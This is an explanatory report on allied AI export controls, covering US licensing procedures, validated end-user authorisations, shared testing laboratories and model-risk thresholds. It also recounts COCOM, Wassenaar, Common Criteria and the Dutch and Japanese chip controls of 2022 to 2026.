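# Pre-Vetted Licences and Shared Testing Laboratories in Allied AI Export Controls

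## What an export licence is and why allies coordinate them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign destination or person. Most goods don't need one. Governments require licences only for weapons and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as certain machine tools and some encryption software. In October 2022 the United States added the most powerful AI chips to the dual-use goods it controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Allied governments have their own licensing systems.

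The US government wants to keep advanced AI technology from China while still supplying friendly countries, and it wants those countries to apply matching restrictions. Officials and researchers have proposed three tools that build on ordinary licensing to make this easier: licences that a government approves in advance for trusted recipients, testing laboratories whose results several governments accept, and common thresholds for deciding which AI models to control.

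### How an ordinary licence works

An exporter begins with five facts about the sale, listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter classifies the item by finding its code on the Commerce Control List, and is responsible for any mistake. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the code 3A090. Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then looks up those reasons in a table of countries. An X in the box for that reason and destination generally means that the shipment needs a licence.

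An item can pass this test and still need a licence because of the buyer or the purpose. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, divide the controls accordingly:

- A list-based control covers a described item, whoever buys it.
- An end-user control covers a named recipient. The main US instrument is the Entity List, which includes the Chinese company Huawei.
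- An end-use control covers a purpose, even when the item is on no list. Since October 2022 the United States has applied one to the production of advanced chips in China.

List-based, end-user and end-use controls each have a weakness. After October 2022, the chip designer Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that fell outside the list, and BIS judged them nearly as good for training AI. Buyers used shell companies to evade earlier end-user controls on sales to the Chinese military. An end-use control works only if someone finds out what the buyer intends to do with the product. US allies all have list-based controls, but their powers to control users and uses are narrower than those of the US.

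If the sale needs a licence and no standing exception covers it, the exporter applies for one. According to the National Law Review, a typical application includes the item's specifications, quantity and value, the recipients and their owners, and the intended use, with contracts and purchase orders attached.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the timetable for licence applications. Within nine days BIS must approve the application, give notice that it intends to refuse, return it, ask for missing information, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and if one doesn't reply in time, BIS assumes it has no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three interagency committees and then to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 calendar days.

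A review can take longer than that limit because BIS does not count time spent waiting for the applicant's answers or consulting other governments where an agreement requires it. If officials meet certain deadlines, BIS also excludes time spent checking the recipient abroad and obtaining assurances from the recipient's government. A large order of chips for a new foreign data centre could involve several of these steps. A slow review is also not necessarily thorough. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation between the departments compromised the integrity of their reviews.

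The licence covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, which the exporter must pass on in writing to the parties they apply to. BIS can also revoke the licence without notice and order back a shipment already on its way.

### Exceptions and pre-vetted licences

According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR require a licence application. Some of the rest go out under a licence exception, a standing rule that allows an export without an individual licence if it meets stated conditions. No official reviews the sale beforehand. Under BIS's *License Exceptions*, an exporter who uses an exception is certifying that the sale meets its conditions, and must keep records in case BIS asks for them.

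A pre-vetted licence is an authorisation granted in advance to a named country, company or facility, so that later transactions need no separate approval. In the main US version, the government checks a foreign recipient and approves it as a validated end user (VEU) for specified items. Suppliers can then ship those items to the recipient under a general authorisation instead of a licence (Federal Register, 2025).

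BIS extended the scheme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the aim was quick and reliable exports, with one authorisation replacing many individual licences. The host country's government also had to give assurances. According to the November 2024 text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, officials assess the operator's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion (the passing of items to a prohibited recipient), its technology plans and its willingness to accept inspections. An approved operator must report every six months on its stock of controlled items, how it is using the computing power, and who its customers are. It may not pass the chips to another company without permission.

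The departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, and any other agencies on the End-User Review Committee, must vote unanimously to approve a recipient, but only a majority is needed to remove one. These rules appear in CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, a copy of the rule as it stood in August 2026.

| | Individual licence | Licence exception | Validated end user |
|---|---|---|---|
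| Whom officials check | The parties to a particular sale | Nobody in advance | The recipient, its facilities and its country's export controls |
| When | Before the licence issues | Afterwards, if at all | Before the first shipment, then through reports and inspections |
| What can end the permission | Expiry, a used-up quantity or value, or revocation | A change in the rule, or suspension by BIS | A majority vote of the committee |

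An operator planning a data centre around US chips therefore worries about how long approval will take and how easily the US government could withdraw it after the data centre is built. Current US pre-vetted licences help much more with approval time than with the risk of withdrawal.

### Chips, model weights and remote access

Chips are the easiest of the three to fit into this system because they are physical goods, shipped across borders in crates, that an inspector can count.

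Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They can be sent as a file, and whoever holds them can run the model. BIS gave them their own control code, 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the provisions on weights were still in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* in August 2026. The same regulations exclude software and technology that the owner has published without restriction, so a control on weights matters only for models whose developers keep the weights private. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. It is called a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and the rule matters to laboratories with international staff.

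With remote access, a company in one country can rent computing power in another, or send questions to a finished model and get answers back, without receiving chips or weights. The older definition of an export, based on shipment and release, fits this badly, but governments have begun to control it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two finished models, and a rule of 16 November 2026 covers remote computing power provided by some foreign data centres.

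### Goods made outside the United States

US jurisdiction continues after the first delivery. Sending a US item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need its own US licence. Foreign products can also fall under the EAR, usually when controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Under the ordinary rule, a foreign-made instrument worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled US components is subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to Brazil. For some chipmaking equipment, there is no minimum share of US content.

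The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover goods with no US parts in them. It applies to specified foreign products made directly from certain US technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. An advanced AI chip made in a Taiwanese factory with US-designed tools is under US jurisdiction, even if its designer and buyer are both foreign. The August 2026 text applies the rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Products under US jurisdiction do not always need a licence, so the exporter still has to check the item, destination, user and use. Similarly, under the provisions on model weights, a model trained abroad in a data centre full of controlled chips could count as a US-controlled product, as could later fine-tuned versions.

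Washington needs allies even with a rule this broad, partly because the rule works only where US technology is somewhere in the production chain, and a supplier can try to design it out. Enforcement is also difficult because BIS officials who check a buyer abroad are working in another government's territory, and that government can prevent the check. Allies also control essential parts of the supply chain. Allen and Goldston point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced AI chips require.

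The EAR offers some reward for cooperation. For one class of lithography equipment, BIS drops its zero-minimum rule if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan added the equipment to its list in 2023 and the Netherlands did in 2024, according to a footnote.

### What happens when one supplier restricts alone

Suppose countries A and B each have a firm that sells equally good AI chips for $20,000 apiece, and a buyer elsewhere wants 10,000 of them. With no controls, the buyer splits the order and each firm makes $100 million in sales. If A bans the sale and B does not, B's firm sells all 10,000, provided it has the capacity. A's firm loses $100 million in sales, and the buyer still gets all the chips it wanted.

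If B joins the ban, the buyer gets nothing, but B's firm gives up $200 million. Because A acted first, that is twice what B's firm would have lost if the two countries had acted together.

The result depends on the chips being interchangeable and on B having spare capacity. If B could make only 7,000 chips, A's ban would leave the buyer 3,000 short until B's firm expanded. One country's control can therefore work for a while and then lose its effect, which is roughly what US officials expected of theirs. One official told Reuters in October 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us" (quoted in Allen and Goldston).

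Substitutes can also come from the restricted firms' own foreign subsidiaries. In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

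### What happens when the restrictions fall on friends

Japan's measure also illustrates the opposite failure, since it applied to a friendly country and drove production out of Japan. In the example of A and B, the buyer could instead be an ally of A. A is willing to let the ally have the chips but requires a licence to make sure they stay there. If the review takes five months and B can deliver in one, the ally has good reason to buy from B. If it does, A loses the sale and the reports, inspections and resale limits it could have attached to its own chips, which works against the licence's security purpose.

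Some evidence suggests that licensing delays give rivals a chance to win orders. In *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), Khalid cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association. Among firms with delayed licences, 82 per cent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. But the survey's respondents have an interest in faster licensing, and because it covers sales to China, it does not show how many allied buyers would switch suppliers.

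More buyers may soon have to choose between seeking a licence and buying elsewhere. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five countries. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) names them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Whether buyers there turn to other suppliers will depend on whether anyone else can sell them comparable chips.

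### The three proposed tools

Pre-vetted licences are meant to reduce delay and uncertainty. Officials do the slow vetting once, before an order is placed, so the supplier can promise a delivery date. Governments still have to decide who qualifies. They often speak of "trusted partners", but the term has no single legal definition. Japan's 2019 list covered countries, whereas US validated end-user status applies to a particular company at particular sites.

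A shared assurance laboratory is a testing facility that several governments run jointly, or accredit under common rules, and whose findings they all accept. It is meant to keep governments from duplicating tests or distrusting each other's results. If three governments each want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer may have to submit to three sets of tests, and the results may conflict because the methods differ. Governments can also keep separate laboratories and agree to mutual recognition, under which one accepts another's test or certificate in place of its own. In both cases, a government relies on work it did not do, possibly when deciding whether to allow the export of a dangerous model.

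Common model-risk thresholds address disagreement over what to control. A threshold is a measurable level of size, capability or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a model becomes subject to review or control. A government might choose 10^26 operations. If A sets its threshold there and B sets one ten times higher, a developer in B can freely export a model that A would have stopped, and the two-supplier problem returns. Agreeing on a number would formally close that gap, but B would still have its $200 million reason to prefer a higher one.

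## Allied export controls and shared product testing before AI, 1949–2021

Governments faced the two-supplier problem long before AI. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies handled it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Paris body where they agreed on what not to export to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. COCOM used early forms of common thresholds and easier licensing for trusted countries. Shared testing developed separately, in the market for computer security products.

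### How COCOM agreed on its lists

COCOM was a gentlemen's agreement, with no treaty and no power to punish, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Each member wrote the group's decisions into its own law. Members kept COCOM's existence secret until 1953. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, explains that domestic politics might have kept many European governments from joining openly, and that doing so might have provoked Soviet retaliation.

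COCOM kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which held the dual-use goods. In 1979 that list had three grades. Members would not sell top-grade goods to communist countries without COCOM's permission. They could sell middle-grade goods up to a set quantity, and lowest-grade goods if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

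A government could propose adding an item to a list or dropping one, others made counterproposals, and the change passed if no member dissented. The lists grew and shrank with the level of alarm. One estimate puts the embargo list at 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. European governments pressed for most of the cuts because they traded more with the East. The United States had less trade to lose. Casey notes that its annual exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million to under $10 million between 1947 and 1952.

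COCOM also used technical thresholds. In 1985 members agreed that they could export goods to China without collective review up to a limit known as the "China Green Line", which was higher than the limit for other communist countries. Technical limits become outdated quickly because a fixed limit on computer speed covers more ordinary machines every year. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export controls, lists one possible remedy, "indexing", which would gradually relax the limit as that class of product improved.

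### Exceptions, vetoes and delay

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which took the case to a weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. The rules allowed 18 days for a decision, then a two-week extension, then further weekly extensions if the requesting government agreed.

Members approved nearly all export requests. They refused 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. American companies also made about half of the requests, many of them for computers. The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls were lax, because companies may not have applied for sales they expected members to refuse. Governments also settled some difficult cases privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

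Delay caused more friction than refusal. A draft report by a presidential task force found that COCOM approval added an average of 40 days to most US export cases. GAO examined 76 requests sent to Washington in 1977 and found that the United States held up more cases than other members did, and for longer. Some US officials didn't know the deadlines existed. Foreign businesses suspected Washington of stalling to help American competitors, while American executives suspected France, Japan and West Germany of letting their own companies evade the rules, though neither side had much proof.

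A member could overrule COCOM by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold high-precision milling machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Japan and Norway were both members, so the common list had not been enough without comparable enforcement. In 1988 COCOM set up a working group on a common standard of licensing and enforcement, which members promised to meet by April 1991.

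At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, against about $1.8 billion in trade between Western and Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though it never carried out the threat. COCOM outlasted the aid by decades. Casey argues that this was because members knew what the others would and would not sell, so they worried less about a neighbour secretly taking the business. In the example of countries A and B, B can give up its $200 million more easily if it can see A giving up its share too.

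### What cooperating countries earned

Trade between COCOM members became easier only slowly. US law required the President to certify countries with good enough export controls, after which most US goods could go to them without restriction. By 1991, the National Academies found, the government had not certified any. In 1990 the United States proposed a general licence for trade within COCOM, but members still disagreed about which goods and destinations should be licence-free.

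COCOM also needed help from countries outside the group that had begun to make controlled goods or could pass them on. It asked them for five things:

- paperwork confirming that imports had arrived;
- control over re-exports of goods from COCOM countries;
- control over exports of their own equivalent products;
- cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment;
- cooperation on enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

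In return, the United States offered better licensing terms in stages, as each country put the five elements in place. Finland and Switzerland had nearly all the benefits by July 1989, including the right to re-export most controlled goods to COCOM countries without US permission. Singapore received two benefits in October 1987, neither of them among the four that the National Academies considered valuable, and had received no more by the end of 1990.

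Other COCOM members had little to offer as a reward for cooperation, because they rarely restricted trade with friendly countries. The United States was lifting a burden that it alone had imposed. Any pre-vetted licence has the same limit, because it is worth only as much as the delay it removes. A country that already buys freely from another supplier has little reason to earn one.

US re-export rules also pushed some foreign companies to design American parts out of their products, a practice common enough for the National Academies to include "de-Americanization" in their glossary. The National Academies proposed relying more on checks of how buyers used the goods, and suggested that COCOM teams or certified private companies could do these checks instead of inspectors from the exporting country. The proposal resembled a shared assurance laboratory for end use, but COCOM closed three years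 later.

### Wassenaar kept the lists and dropped the veto

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many US allies saw COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Its members closed it in March 1994. Two years later, they and other countries, including Russia, started the Wassenaar Arrangement, which still maintains common lists of arms and dual-use goods.

Wassenaar members agree on the control lists by consensus, as COCOM members did, but each decides for itself what to license. According to Casey, a member can export a listed item as long as it notifies the others. If another member has already refused the same sale, the exporting government must consult it first but can then go ahead. COCOM had prohibited members from undercutting each other in this way.

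Consensus is also harder to reach in the Wassenaar Arrangement than it was in COCOM. COCOM had at most 17 members, nearly all of them in one military alliance, whereas Wassenaar has more than 40 with conflicting interests. Russia, once COCOM's main target, can block additions to the control list. Wassenaar has no target country, so its members have never agreed on whom the controls are meant to stop.

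GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not affected China's ability to obtain chipmaking equipment, and that China's lag behind US chip manufacturing had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. A US Senate committee had already called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes. It does give governments a shared technical description of what to control, which many of them copy into national law. The arrangement is therefore much more useful for writing a common threshold than for enforcing one.

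### Validated end users in China

While the allies were loosening their coordination, the United States tried vetting individual buyers. In June 2007, BIS created the validated end-user programme through *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, a rule that also tightened controls on goods for Chinese military use. BIS expected that vetting trusted Chinese companies once would give officials more time to review buyers they knew less about.

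An approved company could use the items only for civilian purposes and at facilities it controlled. It also had to open its records and sites to US officials. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the authorisation in whole or in part. The programme excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. By 2013 it covered two countries, China and India.

BIS named the first five companies in October 2007. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), they had accounted for 18 per cent of the value of licensed US trade with China in 2006, so approving them could in theory have removed a large share of the licensing work. But by June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment and materials had received any under the programme. About 6 per cent of US chipmaking equipment exports to China since October had gone through it, and the rest had gone under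 licences.

The companies gave GAO several reasons. One was still changing its administrative systems and planned to switch from an older type of bulk licence that autumn. Another blamed a slump in the industry. A third said some suppliers preferred their existing licences because BIS had begun asking approved companies to obtain an extra statement from the Chinese government.

BIS wanted that statement because of a dispute over inspections. In October 2007 China barred its companies from hosting foreign export-control investigators without permission, and it asked the United States to stop approving companies until the two governments agreed on terms. BIS tried to use a 2004 agreement on other kinds of checks, which required the extra paperwork. It also hadn't finished its procedures for the visits. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China, but BIS refused, arguing that the 2004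 agreement was enough.

These figures come from the programme's first months. Two approved companies told GAO that the status made long-term planning easier, and foreign chipmakers with plants in China later relied on it, until the United States withdrew it from several of them in 2025. But the inspection problem did not depend on how many companies signed up, because a government can keep US officials out even when a company has promised to admit them.

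### Licences for trusted countries

The Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that BIS introduced in 2011, was based more on the destination. It let exporters ship many controlled items to 36 friendly countries without a licence, and a narrower range to a few others.

The exporter first tells the buyer the item's control code. The buyer then signs a standard Bureau of Industry and Security statement, promising not to send the item to a prohibited destination or user, or for a prohibited use, and to obtain the same statement from anyone it passes the item to. The Bureau's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014) warns that officials routinely check for these statements and that re-exporting without one is a violation.

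Many exporters applied for licences anyway. In December 2023 BIS acknowledged that the exception was underused because of its burdens and proposed changes, according to *Commerce Department Proposes to Ease Licensing Requirements for Strategic Trade Authorization* (2023). In *No need to feel surprised by lower-than-expected usage of STA license exception*, Reed, who works for a customs broker, blames the exception's strict conditions. His view fits the choice exporters face. A licence takes time to get, but officials make the decision and the licence can last four years. The exception avoids the wait, but the exporter has to collect signatures down the supply chain and bears the risk of misjudging the conditions. An exporter that already holds a licence for a regular customer gains little by switching, which was also true of some suppliers to the validated end users.

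The European Union requires less of the buyer. Since 2000 it has had a general export authorisation, now called EU001, that covers most dual-use items going to a short list of close partners, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. The United Kingdom joined the list when it left the EU's system. The authorisation excludes the most sensitive items, and exporters must notify or register with their national authority and keep records. The United Kingdom has similar "open general" licences, for which exporters register online and accept later audits.

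The number of registrations is a poor measure of how much trade uses these licences, because a company registers once and may then ship any number of times. The licences are easy to use largely because they cover countries and goods that officials already consider low-risk. They do not cover exports to a new data centre in a country outside the list.

### How governments came to share security tests

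Companies that sold firewalls or operating systems to several governments once had to pass a separate security evaluation for each. In 1998 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept one another's results, and by 2021 the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had about 30 members. It takes its name from the Common Criteria, the published standard that evaluators use. A product goes through four steps:

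1. The vendor writes a "security target", which specifies the exact version and configuration of the product and the protections it is supposed to have.
2. An accredited laboratory, usually a private company that the vendor pays, evaluates the product against that document.
3. A certification body in one member country reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. The other members accept the certificate in place of an evaluation of their own.

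Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Recognition depends on preventing a careless laboratory in one country from passing products for all of them, so members periodically examine each other's certification bodies.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, with deeper evaluation at each level. Members originally recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, but still accepted elements up to EAL4 for products that met jointly written requirements for their product type. A smaller group of European governments recognises higher levels among themselves for certain products, such as smart cards. Governments have therefore widely accepted one another's shallower evaluations, but accepted deeper ones only within a small group, if at all. This precedent gives the least support for mutual recognition of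 sensitive tests, such as those of whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

Vendors complained about cost and delay. An evaluation at the middle levels could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Windows 2000, released in February 2000, received its certificate in October 2002, a year after the next version, Windows XP, had gone on sale. Critics also argued that too much of the effort went into documents and too little into finding flaws.

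A certificate also covers only the version and configuration the laboratory examined. Members allow a shorter review if a vendor shows that a change has little effect on security, but a major change requires another evaluation. Many customers therefore had to choose between running the certified version and installing the latest security fixes.

Monthly updates make this much worse. If an evaluation takes six months and a developer updates its model every month, the tested version is six updates old when the certificate arrives. The shorter review is also harder to apply. A software vendor can list the files it has changed and explain what they do, but another round of training can alter numbers throughout a model, and no one can reliably tell from those numbers how its behaviour has changed.

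Another option is to certify the developer and keep checking it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which studies security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, outlines a voluntary scheme of this kind that would be run by an industry consortium rather than a government. An outside auditor examines the developer, a committee reviews the result, and a public register lists the certificate. Continuous monitoring, regular scans for weaknesses and incident reports follow. The scheme covers how well a company protects its models from theft and misuse, which changes more slowly than the models do. Certifying the company would not show another government what its current model can do, so tests of dangerous capabilities would still have to be fast enough to repeat at each significant update.

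### How controls leaked and allies built substitutes

Encryption was an early test of whether export controls could contain software. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Exporters of mass-market software could usually use only 40-bit keys, so Netscape sold a weaker browser overseas than at home. In 1995, a researcher in France broke one of these keys in about eight days with ordinary office and laboratory computers. The limit kept strong American products from foreign customers, but anyone able to write strong encryption could still have it.

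The knowledge was also easy to move. The makers of PGP, an encryption program, published its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed them to export, and supporters abroad scanned the pages back into a computer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the failure of the controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

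They see the same problem in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The comparison is weaker for models whose weights stay private. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but reproducing a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power as well as the method. Chips are even harder to copy because they can't be reproduced from a printed book, as encryption code could, though people can still get around chip controls through smuggling or rental.

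Satellite navigation is a precedent for a different worry, that a friendly supplier might cut off access. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Even after that, it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove allies and rivals to spend tens of billions of dollars on duplicate systems, because a supplier's assurances are never fully credible.

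European governments feared losing access to GPS, but they also wanted business for their space industries. Russia and China would hardly have relied on an American military system whatever Washington promised. Galileo, the European system, is still the most relevant case for allied licensing, because its builders had been allied with the United States for decades and most of them belonged to NATO. It began initial services only in December 2016, more than 16 years after Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal, which shows that allies can remain dependent on a supplier long after they start looking for an alternative. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make GPS and Galileo work together, and many phones now use both.

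## Chip controls and differences in allied law, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to all of China, at first without any ally joining it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added control codes for the chips, computers containing them and some essential chipmaking tools, and extended US jurisdiction to many advanced chips made abroad. BIS reviewed licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was in practice a ban.

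The rule also restricted services, meaning work for a customer, even if the worker supplies no controlled item. The United States already used a services control to stop Americans from helping foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). BIS now decided that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons, so an American engineer needed a licence to work there, even on wholly foreign equipment. None of the allies that Allen and Goldston studied interprets its own law that way.

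### The Dutch and Japanese controls

Dutch and Japanese companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron could have taken orders that their American competitors now had to refuse. US officials had been lobbying the Dutch government for years. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence to persuade them to limit exports of ASML's most advanced machines. The Dutch defence ministry had its own security concerns by October 2020, when an internal memo concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

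Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached a deal with Washington in early 2023, and both announced controls that March. Japan's controls covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch controls covered advanced equipment that the Netherlands had not previously controlled and took effect in September, eleven months after the American rule. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis that put China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, with most of it coming from the Netherlands and Japan.

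The Netherlands and Japan later expanded their controls. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its controls to some older lithography machines, and Japan added certain electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the newest chips. The Netherlands added quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items that October. In January 2025 it announced controls on measuring and testing equipment, and Japan proposed controls on another 21 items.

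The 2023 controls were still much narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would leave three things out:

- limits on Dutch and Japanese citizens who help make advanced chips in China;
- controls on named Chinese companies, like those on the US Entity List;
- controls aimed at China's production of its own chipmaking equipment.

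Licensing policy differed too. Japan reportedly did not presume it would refuse applications, and the Dutch trade minister called her country's policy "country-neutral", with officials weighing the destination case by case. Both countries had commercial reasons for caution. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China, and China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch controls.

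### What each government's law allows

Most allied export-control systems grew out of international agreements on weapons, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Because Russia can block additions to that arrangement's control lists, governments that want to control chips have to rely on their national powers, which vary widely. The table shows the law as Allen and Goldston described it in March 2025.

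| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | International lists plus its own items; can single out China and reach foreign-made goods | Entity List, including Chinese chip companies | WMD, plus advanced chip production in China | WMD, which BIS reads to include advanced chip production in China |
| European Union | Common list from international agreements; members may add items | None; uses sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
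| Netherlands | EU list plus its own chipmaking items, for all destinations | None | As EU | As EU |
| Germany | EU list plus 20 items of its own | None | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | International lists plus its own chipmaking items | WMD and certain military uses | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; since August 2024 may add items agreed by a smaller group | List based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
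| Taiwan | Follows international lists; restricts 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Its own entity list | WMD | None in export-control law |

The differences are smallest in the first column. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets members control unlisted items for public security, and the Netherlands cited it for its chipmaking controls. Japan used a 1949 trade law for its own. In July 2024 Germany added equipment for etching chips and inspecting wafers to its national list, and German officials told Allen and Goldston that they did so to align with the United States.

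Controls on particular companies or countries are harder to impose. German officials said they could restrict exports to one country only through sanctions, and EU sanctions need every member state's agreement. None of the allies has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

Some allies cover part of the gap with laws other than their export-control laws. South Korean companies need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". Taiwan has its own list of core technologies and reviews trips to China by people who work on them. It also limits Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip plants.

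Two changes since March 2025 affect the comparison. An update to the EU's common list took effect in November 2025, adding quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, so member states rely less on their own lists for those items. In January 2026 the United States dropped its presumption of denial for some AI chips bound for China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS now reviews applications for chips below a new performance limit case by case. US policy on those chips is now closer to the approach that Washington considered too weak when allies applied it to equipment.

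### A repair visit to a Chinese chip factory

Suppose a lithography machine breaks down in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips for phones. ASML sends an engineer from the Netherlands with ordinary tools and no parts or technical data on any control list.

A Dutch official would have trouble finding a rule to stop an engineer from visiting a Chinese chip factory. The list-based controls don't apply because no listed item is leaving the Netherlands. The country has no list of prohibited customers to which the official could add the factory. Its end-use and services controls cover WMD and some military purposes, not the production of phone chips, which is what the factory does. If the engineer worked for an American toolmaker, US law would require a licence for the same job, because BIS treats help with advanced chips in China as possible support for WMD.

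The controls have a gap in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines and supply spare parts in China. If it did, ASML's servicing did not end.

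The Dutch could still try reading their WMD rules as broadly as BIS does. Allen and Goldston argue that EU governments already have the necessary legal powers and that their narrower reading is a political choice. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new laws.

That is good evidence that officials sometimes understate their powers. It doesn't prove that governments have every power they might need, since a company could argue in court that repairing a machine for making phone chips does not support weapons of mass destruction. But the Dutch and Japanese lists show that legal authority was not the main reason for the delay in 2023, because both governments used powers they had held all along. Former US officials also said that many allied governments did not see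 the security case for the controls, a problem that new legislation would not fix.

### A licence exception for matching controls

In September 2024 BIS offered a reward to countries that adopted the same controls. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed a licence requirement on a set of advanced items for every foreign destination, then created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that controlled the same items. The items included:

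- quantum computers and related components, materials and software;
- equipment for etching chips, and some other chipmaking tools;
- technology for gate-all-around transistors;
- certain 3D-printing equipment and aerospace technology.

The controlled items did not include finished AI chips or model weights. The worldwide requirement was unusual because it applied even to Canada. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) notes that Canada had traditionally been exempt from many US controls.

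A country qualifies for licence-free exports item by item. An exporter finds the item's code in a BIS table and checks whether the destination is listed beside it. In mid-November 2024, for example, a US company could ship a quantum computer to Germany without a licence but needed one for the Netherlands. From 2 December, it could ship to both countries without a licence.

BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) initially named eight countries, and BIS had added six more by 2 December.

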